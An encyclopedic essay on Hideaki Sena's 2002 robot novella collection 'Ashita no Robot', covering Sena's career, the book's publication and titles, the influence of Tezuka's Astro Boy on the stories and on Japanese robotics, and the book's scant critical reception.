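# Hideaki Sena's "Ashita no Robot" (2002): Astro Boy's influence and the bonds between people and robots

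## The author, the book and its stories

*Ashita no Robot* (あしたのロボット, "Tomorrow's Robots") is a collection of five stories about robots by Hideaki Sena, a Japanese novelist who trained as a pharmacologist. Bungeishunju published it in October 2002 and reissued it in 2005 as *Hal*. The last story is named after Atom, the robot boy of Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy* (1952–1968). In the same decade, Sena also published a popular science book on robots, an anthology of robot fiction and a volume of essays on robotics.

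### From mitochondria to robots

Sena (a pen name; his real surname is Suzuki) was born in Shizuoka in 1968. He wrote stories from elementary school on, hoped at first to draw comics and later to write mysteries, and turned to science fiction at 14 or 15. He gave this account to the literary scholar Lisa Lynch in *Tech Flesh 4*, an interview published in the online journal CTheory in 2001. By the mid-1990s he was a graduate student at Tohoku University, studying how mitochondria in rat liver process fatty acids. Mitochondria are small bodies that supply a cell with energy. According to one theory, they descend from bacteria that moved into other cells and stayed.

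His first novel, *Parasite Eve* (1995), is a horror story based on that theory. A scientist, Toshiaki Nagashima, loses his wife Kiyomi after a car crash and keeps some of her liver cells growing in his laboratory. The culture becomes a mass of sentient mitochondria, which take a form resembling her and set out to displace the human race. The book won the Japan Horror Novel Award and topped the bestseller lists. A film and a PlayStation game followed.

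Lynch reads Toshiaki as a Frankenstein figure, a man whose love of genetic engineering blinds him to his own limits. Sena replied more mildly that he wanted to point out that scientists sometimes "fall in love" with their cultured cells or laboratory animals, rather than to insist on the danger of biotechnology. He said that they call cancer cells cute, and that some had told him they could understand the feeling of culturing the cells of one's wife. In the earlier novel, seven years before the stories in *Ashita no Robot*, Sena was already writing about a maker's attachment to the thing he has made, and he treated it as an ordinary part of laboratory life.

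*Brain Valley* (1997), Sena's second novel, won the Nihon SF Taisho Award, which he describes as the Japanese Nebula. It draws on brain research, sign-language studies with chimpanzees and artificial life, and also covers alien abduction and near-death experiences, which Sena tried to treat scientifically. On the reply cards that came with the book, about 56 per cent of respondents rated it difficult or very difficult, and 84 per cent rated it enjoyable or very enjoyable. Readers who return such cards are hardly a fair sample, but Sena concluded from the cards that his readers enjoyed the difficulty and that hard science did not spoil a story.

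Scientists were divided over *Parasite Eve*. Many biochemists welcomed a novel that showed what a laboratory is really like, while others felt that a scientist should not tell a "lie" even in fiction. Sena stood somewhere in the middle, calling his stories a mixture of scientific speculation and popular imagination, in proportions that changed from book to book.

Sena turned to robots after his third novel, *The August Museum* (2000), a fantasy about virtual reality, Egyptian archaeology and museums. When Lynch asked what he was working on, Sena said that he was writing a nonfiction book about robotics and had "a plan to write some novellas about robotics". The nonfiction book must be *Robot 21st Century*, which Bungeishunju published in 2001, and the novellas are almost certainly *Ashita no Robot*, which the same publisher released a year later. Sena's fiction about robots thus followed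 his factual study of them, much as *Parasite Eve* had grown out of a subject he knew from laboratory work.

The Robotics Society of Japan had Sena give a special lecture on science fiction and robotics for its twentieth anniversary, and its journal printed the text in 2003 as *RSJ 20th Anniversary*. He published *Robot Opera*, an anthology of robot fiction and robot culture, in 2004 and his collected essays on robotics in 2008.

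The abstract of a later lecture gives some idea of how Sena thinks about machine minds. In Sena (2011), *なぜミクロスはスネ夫並みの知能なのか* ("Why Is Mikros Only as Intelligent as Suneo?"), an invited talk at Japan's national conference on artificial intelligence, he compared two versions of a story from *Doraemon*, a children's manga about a robot cat. In the story, Doraemon gives artificial intelligence to Mikros, a humanoid hobby robot owned by a boy named Suneo. Mikros becomes as intelligent as a human being in the manga, but only as intelligent as Suneo in the 1986 film.

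Sena argued that this small change of wording matters a good deal to anyone writing fiction about AI. "Human-level" is an abstraction, whereas Suneo is a particular boy who owns Mikros. Sena used the difference to ask how far the idea of human-level intelligence can help a writer. He gave the lecture nine years after *Ashita no Robot*, so it cannot be treated as a guide to the book, but the interest behind it is older. Sena had told Lynch that he loved Tezuka's comics, including *Astro Boy*, and that he had learned to write science fiction from the comics of Fujio Fujiko, the pen name under which *Doraemon* first appeared.

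### Publication, new title and translation

Bungeishunju published the first edition of Sena's *あしたのロボット* in October 2002, at 437 pages, according to CiNii, the union catalogue of Japan's university libraries. CiNii lists 69 holdings in university libraries. The bibliographic site Author Wars lists the book as a hardcover priced at 1,667 yen before tax.

The catalogue also carries a line of sales copy, which misprints the author's name. It describes the book as a masterly collection of robot fiction depicting a *setsunai* future. The word has no exact English equivalent. It covers wistfulness, longing and a tightness in the chest, and Japanese speakers use it of partings and of love that comes to nothing. The book was thus marketed in a mood far from the horror that had made Sena's name. The copy also uses the term "robot fiction" instead of "science fiction". Sena had told Lynch that Japanese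 publishers tended to avoid the "science fiction" label because the genre had no wide market in Japan.

For the 2005 reissue Bungeishunju replaced the original title with that of the opening story, *Hal* (ハル). The publisher's reason is unclear. (A Japanese animated film of 2013 with the same title has nothing to do with the book.)

No English edition of the collection appears to exist, although the English title "Tomorrow's Robots" is sometimes used and can suggest that there is a translation. For instance, the German bookseller Hugendubel uses it in a note about the author printed with *Parasite Eve*. The note also lists the collection among Sena's novels, which is wrong or at least imprecise.

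*Parasite Eve* took ten years to appear in English. The review site Complete Review dates the English edition to 2005, and the trade magazine Publishers Weekly names Tyran Grillo as the translator and Vertical as the publisher. The magazine's reviewer thought the novel had "lost something in translation" and did not believe the premise. An e-book followed in 2016, according to the publisher's page for the novel.

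Sena told Lynch that little Japanese genre fiction reached English readers because very few of the people who could translate Yukio Mishima or Kenzaburo Oe could also translate mystery, horror or science fiction. He had also heard that American readers wanted exoticism from foreign books, and he recalled his amazement at finding a geisha on the cover of the English edition of Banana Yoshimoto's *Kitchen*, a story with nothing exotic about it. He said this before *Ashita no Robot* existed, so he was explaining the general situation rather than what happened to this book. Even a bestseller that had been adapted into a film and a video game took a decade to find an English publisher, and a collection of novellas had much less to recommend it to one.

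### The five stories

The CiNii record for Sena's collection lists the contents in this order:

1. ハル (*Haru*, "Hal")
2. 夏のロボット (*Natsu no Robotto*, "Summer Robot")
3. 見護るものたち (*Mimamoru Monotachi*, "Those Who Watch Over")
4. 亜希への扉 (*Aki e no Tobira*, "The Door to Aki")
5. アトムの子 (*Atomu no Ko*, "Atom's Child")

The book's five stories fill 437 pages, an average of nearly 90 pages each. They are therefore novellas, as Sena had planned, with room for the kind of technical description his readers had said they enjoyed. The record does not include the stories' plots or when they are set, and it is unclear whether any of them first ran in a magazine.

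It is also hard to tell from the catalogue how closely the stories are linked. The entry describes a collection and lists no text between the stories. The titles may follow a plan, however. *Haru*, written here in the phonetic script Japanese uses for foreign names, sounds the same as the word for spring, and *Natsu* means summer. *Aki*, in the fourth title, is a given name that sounds the same as the word for autumn. Three of the five titles therefore follow the seasons in calendar order, although the third title interrupts the sequence and none refers to winter. Sena could easily have intended this pattern, but it could also be a coincidence. Even if it was intended, it would not show that the stories share characters or a timeline.

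The English title of the third story, "Those Who Watch Over", doesn't show two choices Sena made in spelling the Japanese. The verb *mimamoru* means to watch over someone, as a parent watches over a child at play. It is usually written with a character for keeping or defending, but Sena used one that also occurs in the Japanese words for nursing and elderly care. He also wrote *mono* in phonetic script, which leaves open whether it means a person or a thing, while a Chinese character would specify which. Those who watch over might therefore be people, machines or both. The ambiguity is probably deliberate in a book about robots, but *mono* is often spelled phonetically in Japanese, so the spelling is weak evidence of Sena's intent.

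### The robots that readers knew

Japanese readers in 2002 already knew what a robot was. Two years earlier, the roboticist Hideki Hashimoto had discussed the word in an editorial for a University of Tokyo journal, Hashimoto (2000), *Roboticsの現状* ("Present State of Robotics"). He wrote that eighty years after the Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced "robot" in *R.U.R.*, the word was fully established in everyday Japanese and people had clear pictures to go with it. Some of these pictures came from novels, films and comics, while others were of real machines: industrial robots, humanoids that could walk on two legs and dog-shaped pet robots.

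Honda's walking humanoid ASIMO and Sony's robot dog AIBO came to represent the last two kinds, and still do. In *『ロボット』誕生から１００年* ("A Hundred Years Since the Birth of 'Robot'"), the science museum curator Hasegawa (2020) named them alongside Atom and the giant robots of Japanese animation as examples that any visitor would recognise.

Robotics was attracting much more publicity than business. Hirohiko Arai, who worked at a government engineering laboratory, described the field at about the same time as Hashimoto, in *ロボティクス史・ロボティクス論* ("History, Philosophy and Sociology of Robotics"). Humanoids and pet robots were drawing media attention, robot contests were in fashion and academic research was flourishing. But large companies had been pulling out of unprofitable robot divisions since Japan's bubble economy collapsed, and Arai had heard of no new industry that had grown out of robotics. A reader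 of *Ashita no Robot* in 2002 would have seen many robots on television and might have seen an AIBO in person, but was very unlikely to live with a robot capable of a two-way relationship.

It is not known whether Sena modelled any of his robots on AIBO or ASIMO, but he had just written a nonfiction book on robotics and must have been familiar with both. Hasegawa points out that Atom, though fictional, thinks for himself and acts on what he thinks, which sets him apart from ASIMO and AIBO and even from the other famous robots of Japanese comics and animation. This difference suggests why neither real robot would have been enough for Sena. Atom appealed to engineers too. When MIT Technology Review reported on a Japanese humanoid project with a first-year budget of about $8 million, the Australian roboticist Alex Zelinsky wondered why anyone would want to build such machines. The Japanese researchers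 answered that Tezuka's cartoon had inspired them.

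## What the stories take from Astro Boy

Apart from the title of its last story, what *Ashita no Robot* owes to Tezuka has to be inferred largely by comparing its stories with his. The comparison has to start from the manga itself, which was much darker than Atom's later role as a national mascot suggests.

### A robot built to replace a son

Tezuka set the manga in the twenty-first century, in a society that uses robots everywhere. Dr. Tenma, the head of the Science Ministry, loses his son Tobio in a traffic accident and builds a robot that looks exactly like him. According to Tezuka Productions' website, Tenma loves the robot like his real son, but becomes irritated that it does not grow up and sells it to a circus, where it gets a new name and has to work.

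Atom goes free when Dr. Ochanomizu, Tenma's successor at the ministry, wins legal rights for robots. Ochanomizu then takes him in, builds him robot parents and sends him to primary school.

Much of the sadness in the manga comes from Atom being almost human. In *Der Astro Boy-Diskurs*, an essay on the character's place in Japanese technology, Wagner writes that Atom can swallow biscuits but must later take them out of a pouch in his chest. He cannot cry until Ochanomizu installs a mechanism for tears. Wagner adds that he can never feel love or fear, whereas Web Japan's *Happy Birthday Astro Boy!* (2003) presents his heart and emotions as his most important feature. The two accounts conflict, perhaps because Tezuka drew the serial for sixteen years and portrayed Atom's emotions inconsistently.

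Legal rights do not make the robots equal. Inspector Tawashi suspects a robot whenever there is a crime, and several times he suspects Atom. The prejudice is plainer in the television series that Tezuka directed from 1963 to 1966. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Astro Boy*, robots in the series are second-class citizens, and only one robot police officer has the authority to arrest people. In the episode "Cape Town Lullaby", a man stirs up attacks on robots because he believes that they murdered his mother. He does not know that she was a robot and that humans killed her.

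Tezuka later said his real subject was discrimination. Wagner reports that Tezuka, in interviews and in his autobiography, explained the robots as a parable about people who look or think differently. He also said he was much more pessimistic about technology than his publishers and readers, who kept asking him for a hopeful message. He called the optimistic reading of *Astro Boy* wrong, and even a nuisance.

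Tezuka's account of his intentions, given long afterwards, does not settle what he meant at the time. He gave readers plenty of grounds for the optimistic reading, beginning with the manga's first robot law, that robots are born to make people happy. His editor also contributed to that reading. Atom began as a side character in *Ambassador Atom* (1951), and the editor who proposed giving him his own series wanted a robot that "cries, laughs and gets angry for justice". But the plots do show robots being mistreated, however readers interpreted it.

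Sun Minqiao, a scholar of Japanese popular culture, also reads Tezuka's robots as a metaphor for other peoples. In the conference abstract *マンガにおけるロボットのステレオタイプ* ("Stereotypes of Robots in Manga"), Sun calls the gentle robot a "legacy" of imperial Japan's professed ideal that different races should prosper together. On this reading, even the robot's friendliness has a troubling origin, because the ideal came from an empire that ruled the peoples it claimed to befriend.

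Tenma has a close parallel in Sena's *Parasite Eve*, though not in his robot stories. Like Tenma, Toshiaki uses his laboratory to keep something of a dead family member and ends up with a likeness that is not the person he lost. Because Sena grew up on Tezuka's work, Tenma is at least as likely a model as Frankenstein. Sena did not make this connection in his interview with Lynch, so the influence is unconfirmed.

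### 7 April 2003

Tezuka gave Atom a birth date of 7 April 2003, half a century after the manga began and six months after Bungeishunju published *Ashita no Robot*.

Atom's birthday was not always famous. The sociologist of technology Kenji Ito, whose 2007 lecture on the subject Wagner summarises, found that the manga mentions the date only once, briefly, and that nobody had paid it much attention. Atom himself had lost ground among children, who preferred Doraemon and the giant robots of later animation. The public needed reminding, and from 2002 Tezuka Productions and the publisher of the newspaper Asahi Shimbun ran a large touring exhibition about Atom, with a lavish catalogue. Sena's book, which ends with a story called "Atom's Child", came out the same year. It was well timed, but it is not known whether Sena or his publisher had the anniversary in mind.

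Alexander (2003) reported in *Astro Boy A Japanese Citizen?* that, as part of the celebrations, Niiza, a city in Saitama prefecture, would register Atom as a resident at the address of Tezuka Productions, with Ochanomizu as head of the household. At Robodex, a robot show in Yokohama, real industrial robots stood around a figure of Atom in a re-enactment of his birth. In Takadanobaba, the Tokyo district where Atom is built in Tezuka's story, the railway station played a few bars of the television theme whenever a train left. About 270 fans paraded there in costume, and local shops issued discount vouchers in horsepower, with one horsepower worth one yen.

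The Japan Times' *Astro birthday boy is staging a comeback* (2003) also listed new and reprinted comics and a return to film and television. The new television series began on 6 April. Its director, Kazuya Konaka, told Web Japan that "humans have trouble deciding how to treat a robot with a heart". In Tezuka Productions' outline of the plot, anti-robot factions plan conspiracies that lead to the persecution of robots, and one robot tries to found a country for robots that humans have mistreated. The birthday programme therefore kept the darker side of Tezuka's story.

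Wagner counted more than 300 articles mentioning Astro Boy during 2003 in the Asahi Shimbun and its weekly magazine AERA, 97 of them in April. On Astro Boy's fictional birthday, the newspaper's editorial urged Japan to keep pursuing the dream of Atom, as he is called in Japanese, and condemned the military use of robots abroad. Its writer feared that this use would give all robots a bad name, and that people would then throw them away like an old Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s, or abandon them to become circus attractions, as Atom was at first.

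Ito called the revival "cultural engineering". Companies made Atom important because they had licences to sell, journalists because they wanted a national hero, and roboticists because they needed a popular mascot. In Ito's view, they were trying to bring back the postwar faith in science. The exhibition and the licensing support this reading of the birthday. The affection for Atom may still have been real, since such a campaign needs adults who remember him fondly.

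### "Atom's Child" and the other stories

Susanna Fischer translated "Atom's Child" into German as the basis for a master's thesis at Frankfurt. Fischer (2010), in *Astro Boy*, describes a story about the communication among retired professors who want to create Astro Boy. The summary does not cover the ending, so it is unclear whether the professors succeed or what, if anything, they learn about Tezuka's vision.

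Even in this short outline, the plot differs greatly from Tezuka's. Tenma uses a ministry's resources to build a robot to replace his dead son. Sena's professors, as far as the outline shows, have no child to replace. They want to build Atom because Tezuka imagined him. The story thus appears to take place in a world like the real one, where people have read *Astro Boy* as a comic, and Sena mainly borrows the comic's effect on its readers.

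A child who was ten when the manga began in 1952 turned sixty in 2002, so the first engineers who could have grown up with Atom were only just reaching retirement when the story was published. Either Sena's retired professors are among the manga's oldest readers, or the story is set some years ahead. In both cases they have finished their careers and Atom still does not exist. This fits the publisher's marketing of the book as wistful, and it contrasts with Atom's birthday, when a show could stage his birth on schedule.

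The title makes Atom, the most famous manufactured child in Japanese fiction, a parent. Fischer translates it as "Astro Boy's Children", though the Japanese can be singular or plural. If it is plural, the children could be the professors, or everyone who took up robotics because of Atom. A singular "child" would more naturally be the robot the professors hope to build, and Sena may have intended both meanings.

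Any debt to Tezuka in the other four stories is a guess. None of their titles refers to *Astro Boy*, and two recall other science fiction. *Haru* is also the Japanese name of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Aki e no Tobira*, "The Door to Aki", differs by one word from *Natsu e no Tobira*, the Japanese title of *The Door into Summer*, Robert Heinlein's novel about an engineer who invents household robots. *Aki* sounds like the word for "autumn", so the echo of Heinlein is very probably deliberate. It suggests that Sena had American science fiction in mind as well as Tezuka, so the book's robots may not all be based on Atom.

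### Did Astro Boy inspire Japanese robotics?

The professors in Sena's stories act on an idea that was common in Japan when he wrote, that the country builds humanoid robots because its engineers read *Astro Boy* as children. Takahashi (2003) made a strong version of this claim in an editorial note for the magazine of ATR, a Japanese research institute. Takahashi wrote that several generations who had grown up watching Atom were now developing robots, and that only Tezuka's work could explain where the "dream" of Japanese robotics was heading. Takahashi also credited Atom with most Japanese people's good opinion of humanoids. The roboticist Takanori Shibata similarly told MIT Technology Review that, thanks to Atom, people think humanoid robots "always help humans".

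These are two claims, one about engineers and one about the public, and the evidence for the first is better. Fischer names Toshi Doi of Sony and Masato Hirose of Honda among the developers who cite Atom as an inspiration. Hirose, the chief developer of ASIMO, recalled that in 1986 Honda's president told his engineers to build an Astro Boy. The engineers kept the complete manga on a shelf in the laboratory for inspiration, not as a blueprint. Hirose's account describes a specific instruction to a particular team, but it dates from 2002, sixteen years later and in the middle of the Atom revival, when a robot company had good reason to tell such a story.

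In the same year, 1986, the journal of the Robotics Society of Japan, which later printed Sena's lecture, published a discussion between Tezuka and six researchers. According to Wagner, the researchers kept stressing how much Atom had influenced their work, but Tezuka disagreed. He thought their true motive was the human wish to create a likeness of oneself. Tezuka could not know better than the researchers why they had chosen their careers. But people can be wrong about their own motives, and his explanation also covers the many people who tried to build artificial humans before 1951.

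A weaker argument rests on the number of roboticists in Japan. The science journalist Nobukazu Tajika observed that Japan has few scientists for its population, but that a disproportionate number of them are roboticists. This shows that the field is popular in Japan, but not why. Comics could have contributed, and so could the postwar restrictions on military technology, by steering Japanese research towards civilian machines.

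Historians have shown that the Japanese public's interest in robots is older than Atom. In *Before Astroboy*, Ito discusses little-known robot characters from the 1930s onwards, in modernist fiction and later in comics and children's books. Some of the postwar ones anticipated Atom. By Wagner's account, Ito holds that Tezuka took motifs from these predecessors but combined technological optimism with the social hopes of the time as no earlier author had.

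Sun (2021) makes the wider case in a doctoral thesis at Nagoya University, *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究* ("Representations of the 'Robot' in Modern Japanese Popular Culture"). Sun argues that the Japanese liking for robots took shape as the country modernised, and that the reasons for it changed with the period. Sun disputes the explanation Tezuka liked to give foreign reporters, that the Japanese accept robots easily because they have always seen a personality in mountains, rivers and trees. Čapek's *R.U.R.* reached the Tokyo stage in 1924. By 1931 there was a robot boom, which the historian Haruki Inoue has documented in comic storytelling, poems, advertisements, department-store shows and speeches in parliament. Writers then began to imagine robots as weapons, and robots appeared as weapons in children's stories during the war.

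This record is inconsistent with an ancient and constant affection for robots. Sun's history also makes it unlikely that Atom alone created the liking for them. But Atom could still have had a strong effect after 1951, and Sun accepts that Tezuka probably influenced people who build real robots. The most defensible version of the popular claim is therefore that Tezuka gave an existing interest in robots a lovable form, which some engineers of the next generation took as their goal.

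This may not have been good for robotics. Yōji Umetani, a real-life retired professor, complained in 2005 that university robotics in Japan was "dream-oriented". He thought researchers were following their own dreams in projects with little or no practical use, and showing off the results much as Edo-period showmen had displayed mechanical dolls. ASIMO was one of his examples. Prochaska-Meyer and Wagner's *Japan auf dem Weg zu einer Roboter-Gesellschaft?* (2022) discusses a similar gap between the care robots developers produce and what care workers need. Wagner also disputes the image of Japan as a nation that loves robots.

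Sena evidently found the influence on engineers believable, since he built a novella on it. Fischer goes further, using "Atom's Child" both as an example of literature that helps people accept robots and as a source on what Atom means to researchers. But the professors in the story are fictional, so they are poor evidence about real ones, even though Sena knows the field. The premise also doesn't show whether Sena approved of the influence. People who still hope to build Atom after they retire could be admirable, foolish or both, and Sena's remarks to Lynch about scientists who fall in love with their cells suggest that he would have treated them with sympathy either way.

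## Companionship, autonomy and obligation, and what critics said

No available source gives the plots of "Hal", "Summer Robot", "Those Who Watch Over" or "The Door to Aki", so we cannot say what their robots can do, who depends on them or what happens to them when they break down.

According to Author Wars, the cover of the 2005 paperback carries the title in English, as "HAL", as well as in Japanese. The spelling suggests the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* rather than *haru*, the Japanese word for spring. That computer kills members of its crew, so a reader who caught the allusion would expect "Hal" to feature a machine that acts on its own judgment. Sena may have written something quite different. A gentler Hal would suit the wistful tone of Bungeishunju's marketing, and a cover designer could have chosen the spelling without him.

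Author Wars also includes the words "WASTELAND 1" in its entry for the paperback, without explanation. Given the number, there is presumably at least one more piece with that name. If these are short passages between the stories, they would set the whole book in one world, bleaker than the story titles suggest. But "Wasteland" could be the name of a series.

### Sena's views on attachment and machine minds

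Without the plots, the best evidence of how Sena thought about companion robots is what he said and wrote elsewhere. In 2001 he told Lynch that scientists fall in love with their cultured cells, which presumably have no inner life. He was planning his robot novellas at the time, so he very probably realised that people could love a robot whether or not it felt anything. He was also willing to write fiction in which such things do have an inner life, as he had with the sentient cells of *Parasite Eve*.

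Much later, in 2011, Sena gave a talk on Mikros, the toy robot from *Doraemon*. According to the abstract, he planned to begin with an episode from his *Doraemon* novel, published that February, and then discuss fiction about AI from various periods. His keywords included society, creativity and embodiment, the idea that intelligence depends on having a body. This suggests that he did not think a robot's intelligence could be separated from the life the robot leads.

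The comparison between Mikros and his owner, Suneo, has less to do with autonomy, because a robot could be as clever as Suneo and still do only what he told it to.

Sena described the manga's theme as whether a single human being could design a utopian society for robots. In the main plot, a scientist who has given up on humanity builds the first robots of such a society, and their descendants come to Earth to capture people as slaves. To be autonomous, the robots must be free to depart from the scientist's plan, but that freedom also lets them ruin it. He bears some responsibility for what they become because he made them. Sena called the manga a masterpiece, but his praise does not show how he would have answered the question it raises.

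Tezuka gave a different reason for treating robots well. In the story in *Astro Boy Volume 7 TPB*, from Dark Horse's English edition, people work robots like slaves and throw them away, and Atom fights for robot rights. Such rights would protect a robot for its own sake, regardless of who made it or whether anyone was fond of it.

The reason people owe a robot anything matters most when its owner abandons it. If they owe it something only because the owner loves it, the obligation ends when the owner stops caring. The obligation would continue if the robot had a right of its own or if its maker had a duty to it. Sena knew Tezuka's work well, but there is no evidence of which view, if any, he took in *Ashita no Robot*.

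### Reception

There is no confirmed review of the book from 2002 or 2003, and no confirmed award nomination or place in an annual ranking. Sena was a prizewinning, bestselling author with a major publisher, so reviews probably exist but are hard to find online.

The paperback has 402 numbered pages and 14 unnumbered ones, which may contain advertisements or the commentary by another writer that often ends Japanese paperbacks. It cost 590 yen, roughly a third of the hardcover's price. Japanese publishers routinely reissue hardcovers as paperbacks, so the reissue is only weak evidence that the book had sold well.

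Fischer's thesis on "Atom's Child" is the clearest scholarly response, but its argument about the acceptance of robots does not depend on how good the story is.

Researchers were interested in Sena himself. The Robotics Society of Japan gave his anniversary lecture six pages in its journal. But he had also written nonfiction about robots, so the invitation may have had little to do with the stories.
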